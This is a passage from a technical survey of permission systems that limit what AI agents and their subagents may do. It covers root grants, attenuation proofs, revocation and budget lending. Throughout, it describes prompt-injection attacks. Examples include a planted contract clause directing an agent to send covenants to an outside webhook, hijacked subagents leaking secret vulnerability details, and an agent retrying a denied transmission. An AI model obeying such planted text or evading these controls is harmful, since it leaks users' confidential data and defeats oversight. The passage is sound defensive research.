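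One group approved or denied every action, and a second saw only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven out-of-scope actions. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Of the three approaches, standing rules are the closest to a root grant written by the user, but they stopped only 39.6% of the out-of-scope actions, compared with 59.6% for the first group and 53.9% for the second. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third group and the first remained statistically reliable.

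Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, which left the decision until an action came up. When the assistant then asked about out-of-scope actions, they approved 133 of 199. Only 15 out-of-scope actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. All 31 people in this group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and a traveller might well want that. The 17 of 23 approvals for reading private messages are harder to explain. The study involved no attacker, but an attacker who can influence what the agent proposes can also influence what the user sees in the prompt. These results give little reason to expect that users would notice the manipulation.

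### Workflow schemas and a trusted adapter

A company that runs the same kinds of task repeatedly can write a schema for each kind. A trusted program, called an adapter, then selects the schema and issues the grant. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses such an adapter in a system that narrows grants as they pass between agents. Labels such as "confidential contract" come from the connectors that fetch the data, never from text a model wrote. A new external destination needs the user's confirmation or an organisational rule. Outsiders therefore have no direct way to influence the grant. However, a developer can still write a schema that is too broad, a connector can attach the wrong label, and a user can confirm the wrong destination.

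Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and someone has planted a clause in it telling the agent to send all restrictive covenants to an external web address. Three possible root grants differ by a single entry:

| | Suitable | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confidential contract | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Read, transform, delegate |
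| Destinations | Reply to user, internal systems | Reply to user, internal systems, **external web address** | Reply to user, internal systems |
| User gets the summary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent can obey the planted clause | No | Yes | No |

A developer might make the grant too broad by adding the web address because another workflow posts reports there. Another might make it too narrow by thinking of summarising as reading and rewriting, and forgetting that returning the summary counts as transmitting data. The user will complain about the narrow grant the same day. With the broad grant, the summary arrives as usual, so nobody has a reason to look for the leak.

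Tran-Truong and colleagues tested errors of this kind by leaving the enforcement code unchanged and varying only what the adapter produced. They ran 45 attacks across five office workflows, each paired with a legitimate task, under 11 configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grant | 0 | 0 |
| External destination added | 30 | 0 |
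| External destination added and data labels missing | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too wide | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong data label, not covered by the grant | 0 | 45 |
| Permission to transmit missing | 0 | 45 |
| Extra data labels | 0 | 0 |
| Data labels missing | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data label, with a grant to match | 0 | 0 |
| Extra operation | 0 | 0 |
| Extra levels of delegation | 0 | 0 |

Only the external destination led to leaks. With it in place, 15 attacks still failed because they tried to use authority after the user had cancelled the task, and the enforcement code tracks cancellations separately. The result for purpose is odd, since a wider purpose should permit more. The code probably compares purposes as text, so the broader wording no longer matched the task.

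The five harmless errors did no damage partly because the benchmark's attacks needed either a destination outside the correct grant or authority that the user had withdrawn. In a workflow that legitimately emails clients, extra data labels would let the agent send them documents they should not see. The experiment supports reviewing destinations most carefully, but it does not show that companies can neglect the rest of the grant.

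### Conseca and policies written from trusted inputs

Schemas cover only the workflows someone has anticipated. A model can write a policy for any request, and a developer can keep untrusted text away from that model, as CaMeL does with its planner. Conseca, the system in Tsai and Bagdasarian's *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), works this way. Before the agent starts, a separate model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses, the date and the names of files and folders. For each operation, the model writes rules for whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, with a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every action against these rules.

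In one sample request, the user asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The resulting policy forbids deleting mail. It allows sending if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address matches a pattern for work.com, and the subject contains "urgent". According to the written reason, the recipient must be one of the work users on the email list, but the pattern accepts any address that contains "@work.com", even one at work.com.example.org. Conseca relies on experts, possibly automated ones, to catch such mismatches, but a reviewer who reads only the reason would approve this rule.

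Such errors may be common. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports on a model that had one attempt to translate written policies into Rego, a language for access rules. Where the policy limited access to an owner, 60% of the translations left that condition out. In one typical error, "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. The rules were valid code, so a compiler would not have flagged them. *Trident* (2026) limits the damage by letting its policy-writing model select and narrow prepared templates but not write or widen them.

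Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because they tested only one planted email, the result shows that Conseca can block such an attack but gives little evidence of how often it would.

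The exception comes from the same limit that fixed plans have when the steps are in an email. The policy must either allow a wide range of actions or block the task. Adding more trusted context would help, but it would also give outsiders a way to insert instructions, because an email address can be long enough to contain one and whoever sends an attachment chooses its file name.

### Progent and policies that change during the task

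*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy-writing model see tool results and uses a fixed check to limit what the model can do with them. A Progent policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Code blocks a call if any forbid rule matches it or if no allow rule does.

In their main example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A model writes the first policy from the request and the tool list alone, and it changes as follows:

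```
P1: allow search_emails if sender = alice@gmail.com
                       and subject = "TODOs for the week"
P2: P1, plus allow read_emails, get_slack_info, send_slack_msg
P3: P2, but send_slack_msg only if to = alice
```

After each tool call, a model first judges whether the policy might need changing. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result cannot trigger an update at this stage. If the policy might need changing, the model then reads the result and proposes a new one.

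A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that policy P allows. The solver looks for a call that is in A(P′), the set for the new policy, but not in A(P). If there is none, the update only narrows the policy and takes effect automatically. If there is one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Here the step from P1 to P2 is an expansion and the step from P2 to P3 is a narrowing. Between approvals, the sets can only shrink:

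A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if an injection completely controls the model that proposes updates. The attacker could still make the model narrow the policy until the user's task fails, since narrowing needs no approval.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks on agents, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results are weak evidence about monotonic confinement because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Most of the reduction on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which brought attack success down to 2.5% with updates turned off.

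No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. But this setting assumed a user with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious recipient, and Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions that their own rules sent back to them. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which would make careful review more realistic. That share is probably low because Shi and colleagues permitted harmless read-only tools from the start, and because, according to Xiang and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require any change of plan or policy. Debugging a crashed service, where each log points to further files, would produce far more requests for expansion.

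*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand, and that hostile tool results may loosen the rules during updates. The first objection applies to every source of a root grant, while the second applies mainly when nobody reviews expansions properly.

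### CapLite and small models

GPT-4o may write decent policies, but many agents run on much smaller models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether such models can write their own security rules. They ran 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In each test, the same model filled every model role in the defence. The defences included Progent and CaMeL, as well as IPIGuard, whose model plans a graph of tool calls before reading any data, and DRIFT, whose model writes an expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments.

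| Average over 15 models | Utility, no attack | Utility, under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

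The effect of an error depended on what the model wrote. Progent's policies determine what the agent may do, so mistakes in them let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Utility also dropped when there was no attack, which shows that the mistakes blocked legitimate work too. CaMeL's model writes the program that runs, so its mistakes mostly made the task fail. With one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program.

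Attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, partly because the larger models were also better at following injected instructions. This trend may not continue to the strongest models. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, every policy-writing model kept attack success below 5%.

CapLite, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, takes its permissions from the user's own words. It works in five steps:

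1. Code sorts tools into reading and writing tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. It also marks the arguments that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount, a file identifier or a web address.
2. A planner that sees only the request and the tool documentation lists every write the task needs, leaving placeholders for unknown values.
3. The model looks things up with read-only calls, which it can adapt to what it finds.
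4. For each placeholder, the model picks from values that code has extracted from the results. It also writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Code allows a write only if it is on the planner's list and every marked argument exactly equals something in the request. If a value is missing, CapLite asks the user.

Injected text therefore cannot add a write or direct one to a recipient the user did not mention. It can still affect dates, message text and the final answer. CapLite does not stop one attack goal, which only asks for a sentence in the answer, and Xu and colleagues left that goal out of the attack count. A user can also mention a value without authorising it. If a request ends "don't copy this to bob@example.com", Bob's address becomes an acceptable recipient, and he stays off the email only if the planner reads the sentence correctly.

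None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded, as the design predicts. In tests on eight of the models, removing CapLite's final check let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed, and allowing the planner to add writes after reading tool results let 53 succeed.

Without an attack, CapLite failed 1,046 of 1,455 runs. Xu and colleagues assigned each failure one main cause, using a rough method that compares the names of the tools called but not their arguments:

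| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The planner listed the wrong writes or missed some | 42.8% |
| Everything ran, but the task still failed | 38.4% |
| A tool returned an error | 10.5% |
| CapLite asked the user for a value | 8.0% |
| Other refusals | 0.2% |

Most failures thus came from weak models rather than refusals. The security check still reduced utility when there was no attack, from 31.2% without the check to 25.6% with it on the eight models. Nobody answered CapLite's questions during the test, so each one counted as a failure. A better planner would not prevent these failures, though it would prevent many of the others.

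Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions by letting CapLite accept a file or calendar entry whose name matched words in the request. They rejected the idea because attackers who planted a record with the same name succeeded in 23 of 103 test runs.

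## How a sub-grant is derived from its parent

Once an agent has a root grant, its planner can hand parts of the task to subagents. The planner proposes a sub-grant for each subagent, and the enforcement layer creates it only if it gives no authority beyond the planner's own grant. A planner that makes a mistake or is misled by a prompt injection therefore can't hand out authority it lacks, though it still decides how much to narrow each sub-grant.

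DelegateGuard, whose trusted adapter issues root grants from workflow schemas, has a compact version of this check. L3M, a larger system from Amazon, adds budgets and machine-checked proofs.

### DelegateGuard's grants

Tran-Truong and colleagues define a grant as a tuple of seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

In the contract example, an orchestrator writes the summary and delegates the formatting to a second agent. The planted clause still contains an instruction to send the covenants to an outside web address. The table shows the orchestrator's grant, a valid sub-grant for the formatter, and a request that the code rejects. The depth values are illustrative.

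| Part | Meaning | Orchestrator | Formatter | Refused request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | Holder | Orchestrator | Formatter | Formatter |
| p | Purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format | contract.summarize/format |
| L | Labels of the data the holder may handle | contract.confidential | contract.confidential | contract.confidential |
| O | Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit | transform, transmit |
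| S | Sinks (destinations for data) | user.response, internal | user.response | user.response, **external.webhook** |
| d | Levels of delegation still allowed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | Revocation bit | Not set | Not set | – |

Each grant belongs to a capability, and each capability records the parent capability it was derived from. The enforcement layer stores the grants in a table that agents cannot edit.

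To create a child grant G′ from a parent G, the code first checks that the parent is still active and has a depth above zero. It then requires all of the following:

p′ ≼ p,  L′ ⊆ L,  O′ ⊆ O,  S′ ⊆ S,  d′ < d

The symbol ⊆ means that every item in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. Purposes are nested like file paths, so p′ ≼ p means that p′ is p itself or lies beneath it, as contract.summarize/format lies beneath contract.summarize. The rule doesn't compare holders, because a sub-grant is meant to give authority to someone else.

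The formatter's sub-grant meets all five conditions. The refused request meets four but fails S′ ⊆ S, because external.webhook is not among the orchestrator's sinks. An orchestrator that had obeyed the planted clause might make this request. Fixed code refuses it before the formatter receives anything, so no second model can use the extra sink.

The formatter may also read the planted clause and try to obey it under its valid sub-grant. DelegateGuard describes each proposed action as another tuple:

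a = ⟨hₐ, pₐ, oₐ, sₐ, Lₐ, chₐ⟩

These are the agent proposing the action, its stated purpose, the operation, the sink, the labels on the data it would move, and the channel that influenced it, such as a tool result or a message from another agent. The channel goes into the audit log and has no effect on the decision. The code allows the action only if

hₐ = h,  pₐ ≼ p,  oₐ ∈ O,  Lₐ ⊆ L,  sₐ ∈ S,

and every capability from this one up to the root is still active. Sending the covenants to the webhook passes on holder, purpose, operation and labels, but fails on the sink. Returning the formatted summary to the user passes every condition.

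The purpose condition is weak on its own because a hijacked agent can state any purpose. A false purpose gains the agent little, since the limits on data and destinations still apply. The label condition works only if the agent doesn't supply Lₐ itself. Otherwise it could declare no labels and always pass, because the empty set is a subset of every L. The connectors therefore attach the labels, and other code must preserve them when an agent summarises or rewrites the text.

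### Why no descendant exceeds the root

The child rule compares a grant only with its immediate parent, yet it bounds a chain of any length. Let G₀ be the root grant, G₁ a grant made from it, G₂ a grant made from G₁, and so on. The claim is that for every k,

pₖ ≼ p₀,  Lₖ ⊆ L₀,  Oₖ ⊆ O₀,  Sₖ ⊆ S₀.

The proof is by induction:

1. For k = 0 the claim holds because every set is a subset of itself, and every purpose lies within itself.
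2. Suppose the claim holds for Gₖ. The code created Gₖ₊₁ only after checking that Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ. Since Sₖ ⊆ S₀, every sink in Sₖ₊₁ is also in S₀. The same argument works for labels and operations, and a purpose beneath pₖ is also beneath p₀.
3. The claim therefore holds for every k.

An action under Gₖ needs a sink in Sₖ, so it can reach only sinks in S₀. Hijacked subagents that pass data to one another through shared memory are also limited to S₀, because none of them has a sink outside it. Depth falls by at least one at each step, which limits a chain to d₀ sub-grants but doesn't limit how many children one parent can create.

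The proof holds regardless of how a model behaves, provided that agents cannot forge capabilities, every action passes through the enforcement layer, and the code compares grants correctly. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the same induction for packaged agent skills that call one another.

Grants can also contain conditions. Under the rule in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), permissions can only shrink along a chain of grants, while conditions can only accumulate. The paper gives the example of an assistant that may send an expense summary to a manager only after the manager approves. A sub-grant may add a second approval but must keep the first. A rule that compared only permissions would let a subagent send the summary without approval.

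Grants are easy to compare when they are lists of names, as in DelegateGuard, but harder to compare when they describe data. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for distributed agents, points out that permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records. Code can verify this only if someone has defined how the two descriptions relate. An error in that definition invalidates step 2 of the proof and can give a child more authority than its parent.

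DelegateGuard's code treats a slash as the separator between levels of a purpose, but its top-level purpose names contain dots. A grant for "contract" would therefore not cover "contract.summarize", which is consistent with the odd result for wide purposes in the adapter experiment. In that experiment the mismatch only blocked work, but a comparison that accepted too much would let a child exceed its parent's authority.

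### Revoking a subtree

A user may cancel a task while subagents are still working on it. Many agent frameworks keep a queue of pending work, so a subagent can resume work after the cancellation. To prevent this, when DelegateGuard revokes a capability, it sets the revocation bit on that capability and on everything derived from it. The action test also denies an action if any ancestor of the capability has its revocation bit set.

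Suppose the user cancels the contract summary just before the formatter finishes. The formatter then tries to return the summary to the user, which its sub-grant allows. The code denies the action because the orchestrator's grant is no longer active. Revoking only the formatter's capability would leave the orchestrator free to start another formatter.

This is simple with one table in one process. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), grants travel as signed tokens, and the verifier walks from the token in use back to the root. At each step it checks the signature, the narrowing and whether anyone has revoked that link, without relying on earlier checks. Old authority can also return through saved state. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), agents resume from checkpoints that may contain permissions since withdrawn, so the system keeps only the restored permissions that current grants still support.

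Revocation is also slower when a subagent runs on another machine and loses its connection. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has each grant record the longest revocation delay its issuer will tolerate, and recommends short-lived grants for dangerous permissions. DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry times, but its rule could easily include them by requiring a child grant to expire no later than its parent. Wei and Xiong note that no design can recall data an agent has already sent.

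### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues used the 45 attacks from the adapter experiment as their main benchmark. Its workflows are email triage, calendar scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer follow-up. The attacker could place text in a tool result, in shared memory or in a message between agents. There were three attack goals:

- send data to a destination outside the task
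- create a sub-grant with more authority than its parent
- act after the user has revoked the grant

Each combination of workflow, channel and goal is one attack. The paired legitimate tasks are controls, so a system that blocks everything would score badly.

DelegateGuard scored perfectly on scripted proposals under a correct grant, but every attack broke one of its rules, so the result mainly shows that the code matches its specification. Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran the check on 517,401 messages from the Enron email archive. It allowed every reply to the user and blocked every matching attempt to reach an outside address. The code checks only labels and sinks, not message text, so the real emails tested its capacity more than its security.

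The next test used two small open models as subagents that had read the injected text. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked them all. Current frontier models would probably propose far fewer, but the code's decisions don't depend on which model made the proposal.

The most realistic test let Qwen2.5-7B agents exchange free-form messages over several turns. When the code denied an action, the agent saw the reason and could try once more. The 90 runs, half of them attacked, covered a single worker, a chain of agents, and agents with a shared memory. The agents proposed 102 unsafe actions. In one email attack, the agent tried the same forbidden transmission again after a denial, and the code denied it again. Without enforcement, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data. With DelegateGuard, 9 did, and all 45 benign runs finished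 their tasks.

All nine leaks came from code review, one in each of that workflow's nine attacked runs. The agent handles details of a vulnerability that is still secret and posts a review comment on a repository that outsiders can read, so its grant has to allow both the secret data's label and the public sink. If a hijacked agent puts the secret details in the comment, the comment still passes the action test because it has the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink as a harmless one. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores the content and amount of data has this limit. A stricter root grant could have stopped the leaks only by stopping the review as well.

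A fixed list of permitted destinations for each workflow, a much simpler defence, reduced leakage as much as DelegateGuard did. In 450 scripted runs of the same workflows, about 73% of attacked runs leaked without enforcement, and 20% leaked with either defence. DelegateGuard did better only on ten extra cases, which it denied and the list allowed. In five, the agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

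The benchmark probably understates the value of narrowing. Each workflow has only one legitimate destination, so a list for the whole workflow is already about as narrow as any sub-grant could be. In a task that needs several destinations, sub-grants could limit each subagent to a different one, while a shared list would let every subagent use all of them. The check takes only one to two microseconds per decision.

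### L3M's grants and tokens

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) apply attenuation in *L3M* to agents that can run for days, write their own tools and start other agents. They wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, so they can prove properties of the code that runs, not only of a separate formal description of it. They assume an attacker has already taken over the agent's model and ask what that model can then do.

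L3M stores its agents' state in a shared Git repository, including a ledger of every agent, its parent and the grants it has received. Ordinary agents cannot write to the ledger. A grant has separate settings for permissions such as Git access, web hosts, mail recipients, shell commands and starting subagents. The subagent setting has three levels: no subagents, only subagents that end when the call that started them returns, and subagents that persist.

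An agent requests a subagent under a specific grant. The code compares the request with the parent's current grant in the ledger. If the request is wider in any respect, the code refuses it rather than trimming it to fit. Suppose a parent with no network access requests a researcher that can fetch pages from one website. L3M starts no researcher, and the refusal immediately shows the parent that its plan won't work. A system that trims, such as the one Muruaga (2026) describes in *Bounded Agents*, computes the overlap of two sets of permissions, so it would start a researcher that can't fetch pages. Trimming does let work continue if the extra permission wasn't needed.

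When an agent starts, L3M turns its grant into capability tokens, which have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read. It creates one token for each kind of authority in the grant. Every function that touches files, processes, the network, Git or the model requires the matching token as an argument. A simplified version of the web function looks like this:

```
fetch : NetCap -> HttpRequest -> result
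```

NetCap, the network token, lists the hosts the agent may contact. Only the module that defines NetCap can create one. If a tool tries to call fetch without a token, or to create its own, the program does not compile.

The model can still output a request for anything, including a page on a forbidden host. L3M therefore offers the model only tools for which a token exists, so an agent with no network access has no web tool to call. When the model calls a tool, the code checks the arguments against the token. It compares web addresses with the hosts the token allows, and it refuses file paths that lead outside the agent's folders, including through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location).

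### Programs that agents write for themselves

An agent often repeats a series of steps, such as opening every file in a project to collect unfinished items marked TODO. In L3M it can write the series as a Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. The scan then runs without calling the model for each file. Self-written code is an obvious way to gain authority, so L3M checks each program before admitting it:

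- **Form.** The file must be a single expression with no unsafe code, no new unproved assumptions, and no attempt to create a token. The code checks the file's shape before Lean fully processes it, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
- **Type.** The program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, such as reading files or fetching pages. If it uses an undeclared one, the Lean type checker rejects it.
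- **Fit.** L3M offers the program as a tool only if the agent already holds tokens for everything the program declares.

At run time, the program receives the agent's own tokens. The TODO scanner declares only file reading, so it can read only what its author could already read. A program can start subagents, but each goes through the same comparison of grants. The agent becomes more capable without gaining authority. A person can see what a program might do by reading its declaration.

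Eisenach and colleagues measured how these restrictions affect performance on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They ran 37 tasks with Claude Opus 5, three attempts each. With a shell and no review of risky commands, L3M solved 41.7% of tasks at least once. Without a shell, so that every tool was either reversible or limited by a token, it solved 27.0%. Turning off the agent's own programs as well lowered this to 24.3%, a difference of one task. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks bypassed. L3M trails Claude Code partly because it is an untuned first version, but the large drop from removing the shell comes from tighter authority.

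### Lending a budget

Attenuation alone does not enforce limits on quantity. A parent that may read a file can let ten children read it without expanding the parent's authority. But if a parent may make one purchase and permits two children to make one purchase each, the children can buy two items even though each sub-grant is within the parent's limit. Wei and Xiong use this case to show that limiting each agent does not limit the task as a whole.

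L3M therefore lends budgets instead of copying them. It counts in model calls, which it calls fuel, and subtracts each loan from what the parent can still spend. Suppose a person gives an agent a limit of 100 calls:

| Event | Left for the parent | Lent to A | Lent to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent makes 20 calls | 80 | – | – |
| It lends 30 calls to A and 25 to B | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| It asks to lend 40 to a third subagent, and the code refuses | 25 | 30 | 25 |
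| B makes 10 calls and retires, returning 15 | 40 | 30 | – |

L3M's budget theorem concerns the second row. After a successful set of loans, the children's limits plus whatever the parent has left cannot exceed the parent's original limit:

Σᵢ limit(childᵢ) + available(parent) ≤ limit(parent)

Here 30 + 25 + 25 = 80, which is 100 minus the 20 the parent had already used. If A lends part of its 30 calls to its own subagents, the same rule applies, so A and its subagents together still have 30.

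The theorem covers one batch of loans, but not the return in the last row. On a return, the code must credit the parent only with the calls B didn't use. If it credited all 25, including the 10 that B had used, the parent would have 50 left and the total would be 20 + 30 + 10 + 50 = 110 calls, over the limit of 100. Eisenach and colleagues state that extending the result to a whole run requires a further proof about later loans, returns and updates. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) states a bound for a whole tree, including retries, which draw on the same pool as the first attempt. Its code checks the planned budgets before any model runs.

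*Concordat* (2026), a framework for structured conversations between agents, also subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with 100 calls could grant a child −50 and end up with 150. The next release fixed this. L3M avoids this error because it stores fuel as a natural number, which can't be negative.

Budgets for payments and other outside actions have a further problem, because the sender may not know whether an action happened. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, work through a case with a budget of two payments, one each for workers A and B:

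1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, assumes A has failed, and returns A's unit to the parent.
4. B receives that unit and makes a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two, although each loan and refund looked correct when it happened. Zhu and Wang keep A's unit reserved until the payment service confirms what happened. A timeout alone never frees it. If nobody can find out what happened, the system writes the unit off permanently. This wastes some budget but keeps the total within the limit.

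Splitting a budget in advance can also make each share too small to use. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested three subagents whose calls could each use up to 31 units. An equal split of 60 units gives each subagent 20, so the code refuses all three, though a shared pool would have let one of them run. With 100 units, each gets 33, and all three finish, using 69 units in total.

A shared pool avoids this waste, but the code has to check the balance and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise two subagents can both see that one unit is left and use it. Wei and Xiong prove that such reservations keep a task within its budget however many subagents share it. They add that a user could get n budgets by splitting a goal into n tasks, so a company also needs a limit on the total across each user's tasks.

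### What L3M's theorems prove and assume

The Lean theorems are about individual checks in L3M's code. Each one depends on parts of the system that it does not cover:

| Subject | What Lean has checked | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-grants | A new subagent's grant lies within its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself | Changes a person makes to grants later |
| Tokens | L3M creates a token only for authority that the grant confers | That nobody can forge a token, which a build-time check enforces |
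| Budgets | One batch of loans stays within the parent's limit | Later loans and returns |
| Agent-written programs | Every definition the program uses directly is on the approved list | Lean's processing of the source, and the code that carries out the operations |
| File paths | The text of a path cannot climb out of the agent's folders | Symbolic links, which separate code checks at run time |

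The theorem about the whole tree is more complicated than the induction for DelegateGuard. Eisenach and colleagues prove that each descendant's grant lies within the root's stored grant plus the Git branches and mail access belonging to its ancestors. The addition is needed because every agent automatically has its own branches and mailbox, which its stored grant doesn't list. When it gives a subagent access to them, the subagent's grant contains something that the root's stored grant lacks. The paper includes a counterexample, checked in Lean, in which this happens after only one level of delegation. The addition looks harmless, since the ancestors could already use these branches and mailboxes, but an informal argument could easily have missed it.

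The corrected theorem also allows for grants that change after a subagent starts. An agent can give more authority to a grandchild, and the code compares the new grant with the issuing agent's own. A grandparent with network access can therefore give that access to a grandchild whose parent lacks it. The grandchild then exceeds its parent's limit but stays within the root's. If a person widens a grant partway through a task, the theorem stops applying to that ledger, because there is no limit on what a person may grant.

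No theorem covers a complete session. Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the separate checks together make the system secure, and they did not test L3M against prompt injection. Their argument assumes that the Lean compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, Git and several other programs work correctly. It does not cover agents whose grant includes a permission called wild, which gives access to a shell with no sandbox. Such an agent can rewrite its own grant with one shell command, and under the default settings the only safeguard is a review of that command.

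## How grants reach subagents in working systems

DelegateGuard looks up grants in a table inside one process, and L3M uses a ledger in one shared repository. When a subagent runs on another machine or at another company, the service it calls needs another way to check what the subagent may do. The service can query a central server, read a token the subagent presents, or accept only tokens from an issuer that takes part in every hand-over of authority. The choice determines who can narrow a grant and how quickly someone can withdraw it.

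### A server, a signed token or an issuer

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the whole record on one server. It stores a graph of users, agents, sessions and resources, and every tool consults it before acting. Suppose Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the server opens a session for the agent in the engineering department's workspace. For any folder,

agents that may view it = (agents with a live session in the folder's workspace) ∩ (agents linked by delegation to a person who may view it).

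When the hour ends or someone removes the session, the agent drops out of the intersection and its next request fails. The chain of delegation can run through several agents, so a subagent can get access too. But the basic schema doesn't compare a subagent's workspace with its parent's. If the software opens the subagent's session in a wider workspace, the subagent can view folders that its parent can't, as long as a person at the start of the chain may view them. Whoever assigns the sessions must therefore keep a subagent's access within its parent's.

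Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose a document service with secret key K has given the orchestrator in the contract example a token for all contracts, and the orchestrator wants a subagent to read only one:

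```
t0 = HMAC(K,  token id)                   orchestrator's token
t1 = HMAC(t0, "document = contract-17")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "operation = read")         subagent's token
```

The subagent receives the token id, the two conditions (called caveats) and t2, but not t0 or t1. When it presents these, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with t2, and checks each caveat against the request. To remove the "read" caveat, the subagent would need t1, which it cannot work out from t2. It can add further caveats for a subagent of its own.

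Every caveat in a macaroon must hold, so adding one can never permit new requests. If the subagent appends "operation = write" after "operation = read", the macaroon permits nothing. Attenuation in DelegateGuard, by contrast, depends on comparing two grants correctly. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that a manager has approved the request.

The drawback is that checking a macaroon requires the secret key. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that every service that can verify a macaroon can therefore also forge one. This is harmless when a service checks only its own tokens, but not when several companies must check the same token. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to create it. According to *Vouchsafe* (2026), a Biscuit token also carries facts, rules and checks written in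 a small logic language.

OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application use an account at another, takes a more centralised approach. Under the IETF's 2020 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a service sends the token it has received to an issuer and gets back a new one for its next call. Depending on its policy, the issuer can limit the new token to one service or to fewer permissions. The holder can't narrow a token without the issuer.

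| | Table on one server | Macaroon or Biscuit token | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The server applies its rules | The holder adds conditions | The issuer decides |
| Expiry | The server checks a time limit in its record | The earliest expiry condition applies | The issuer sets a date for each new token |
| Theft | The thief has to pass as the agent | The thief can do whatever the conditions allow | The thief can use the token until it expires |
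| Revocation | The server deletes the record | The service needs short lifetimes or an online check | The issuer refuses further exchanges, but tokens already issued may still work |
| Contact needed | Server, for every action | None, unless a condition requires it | Issuer, for every hand-over |
| Standing in 2026 | Common in ordinary software, prototypes for agents | Working libraries, no standard for macaroons | Published standard |

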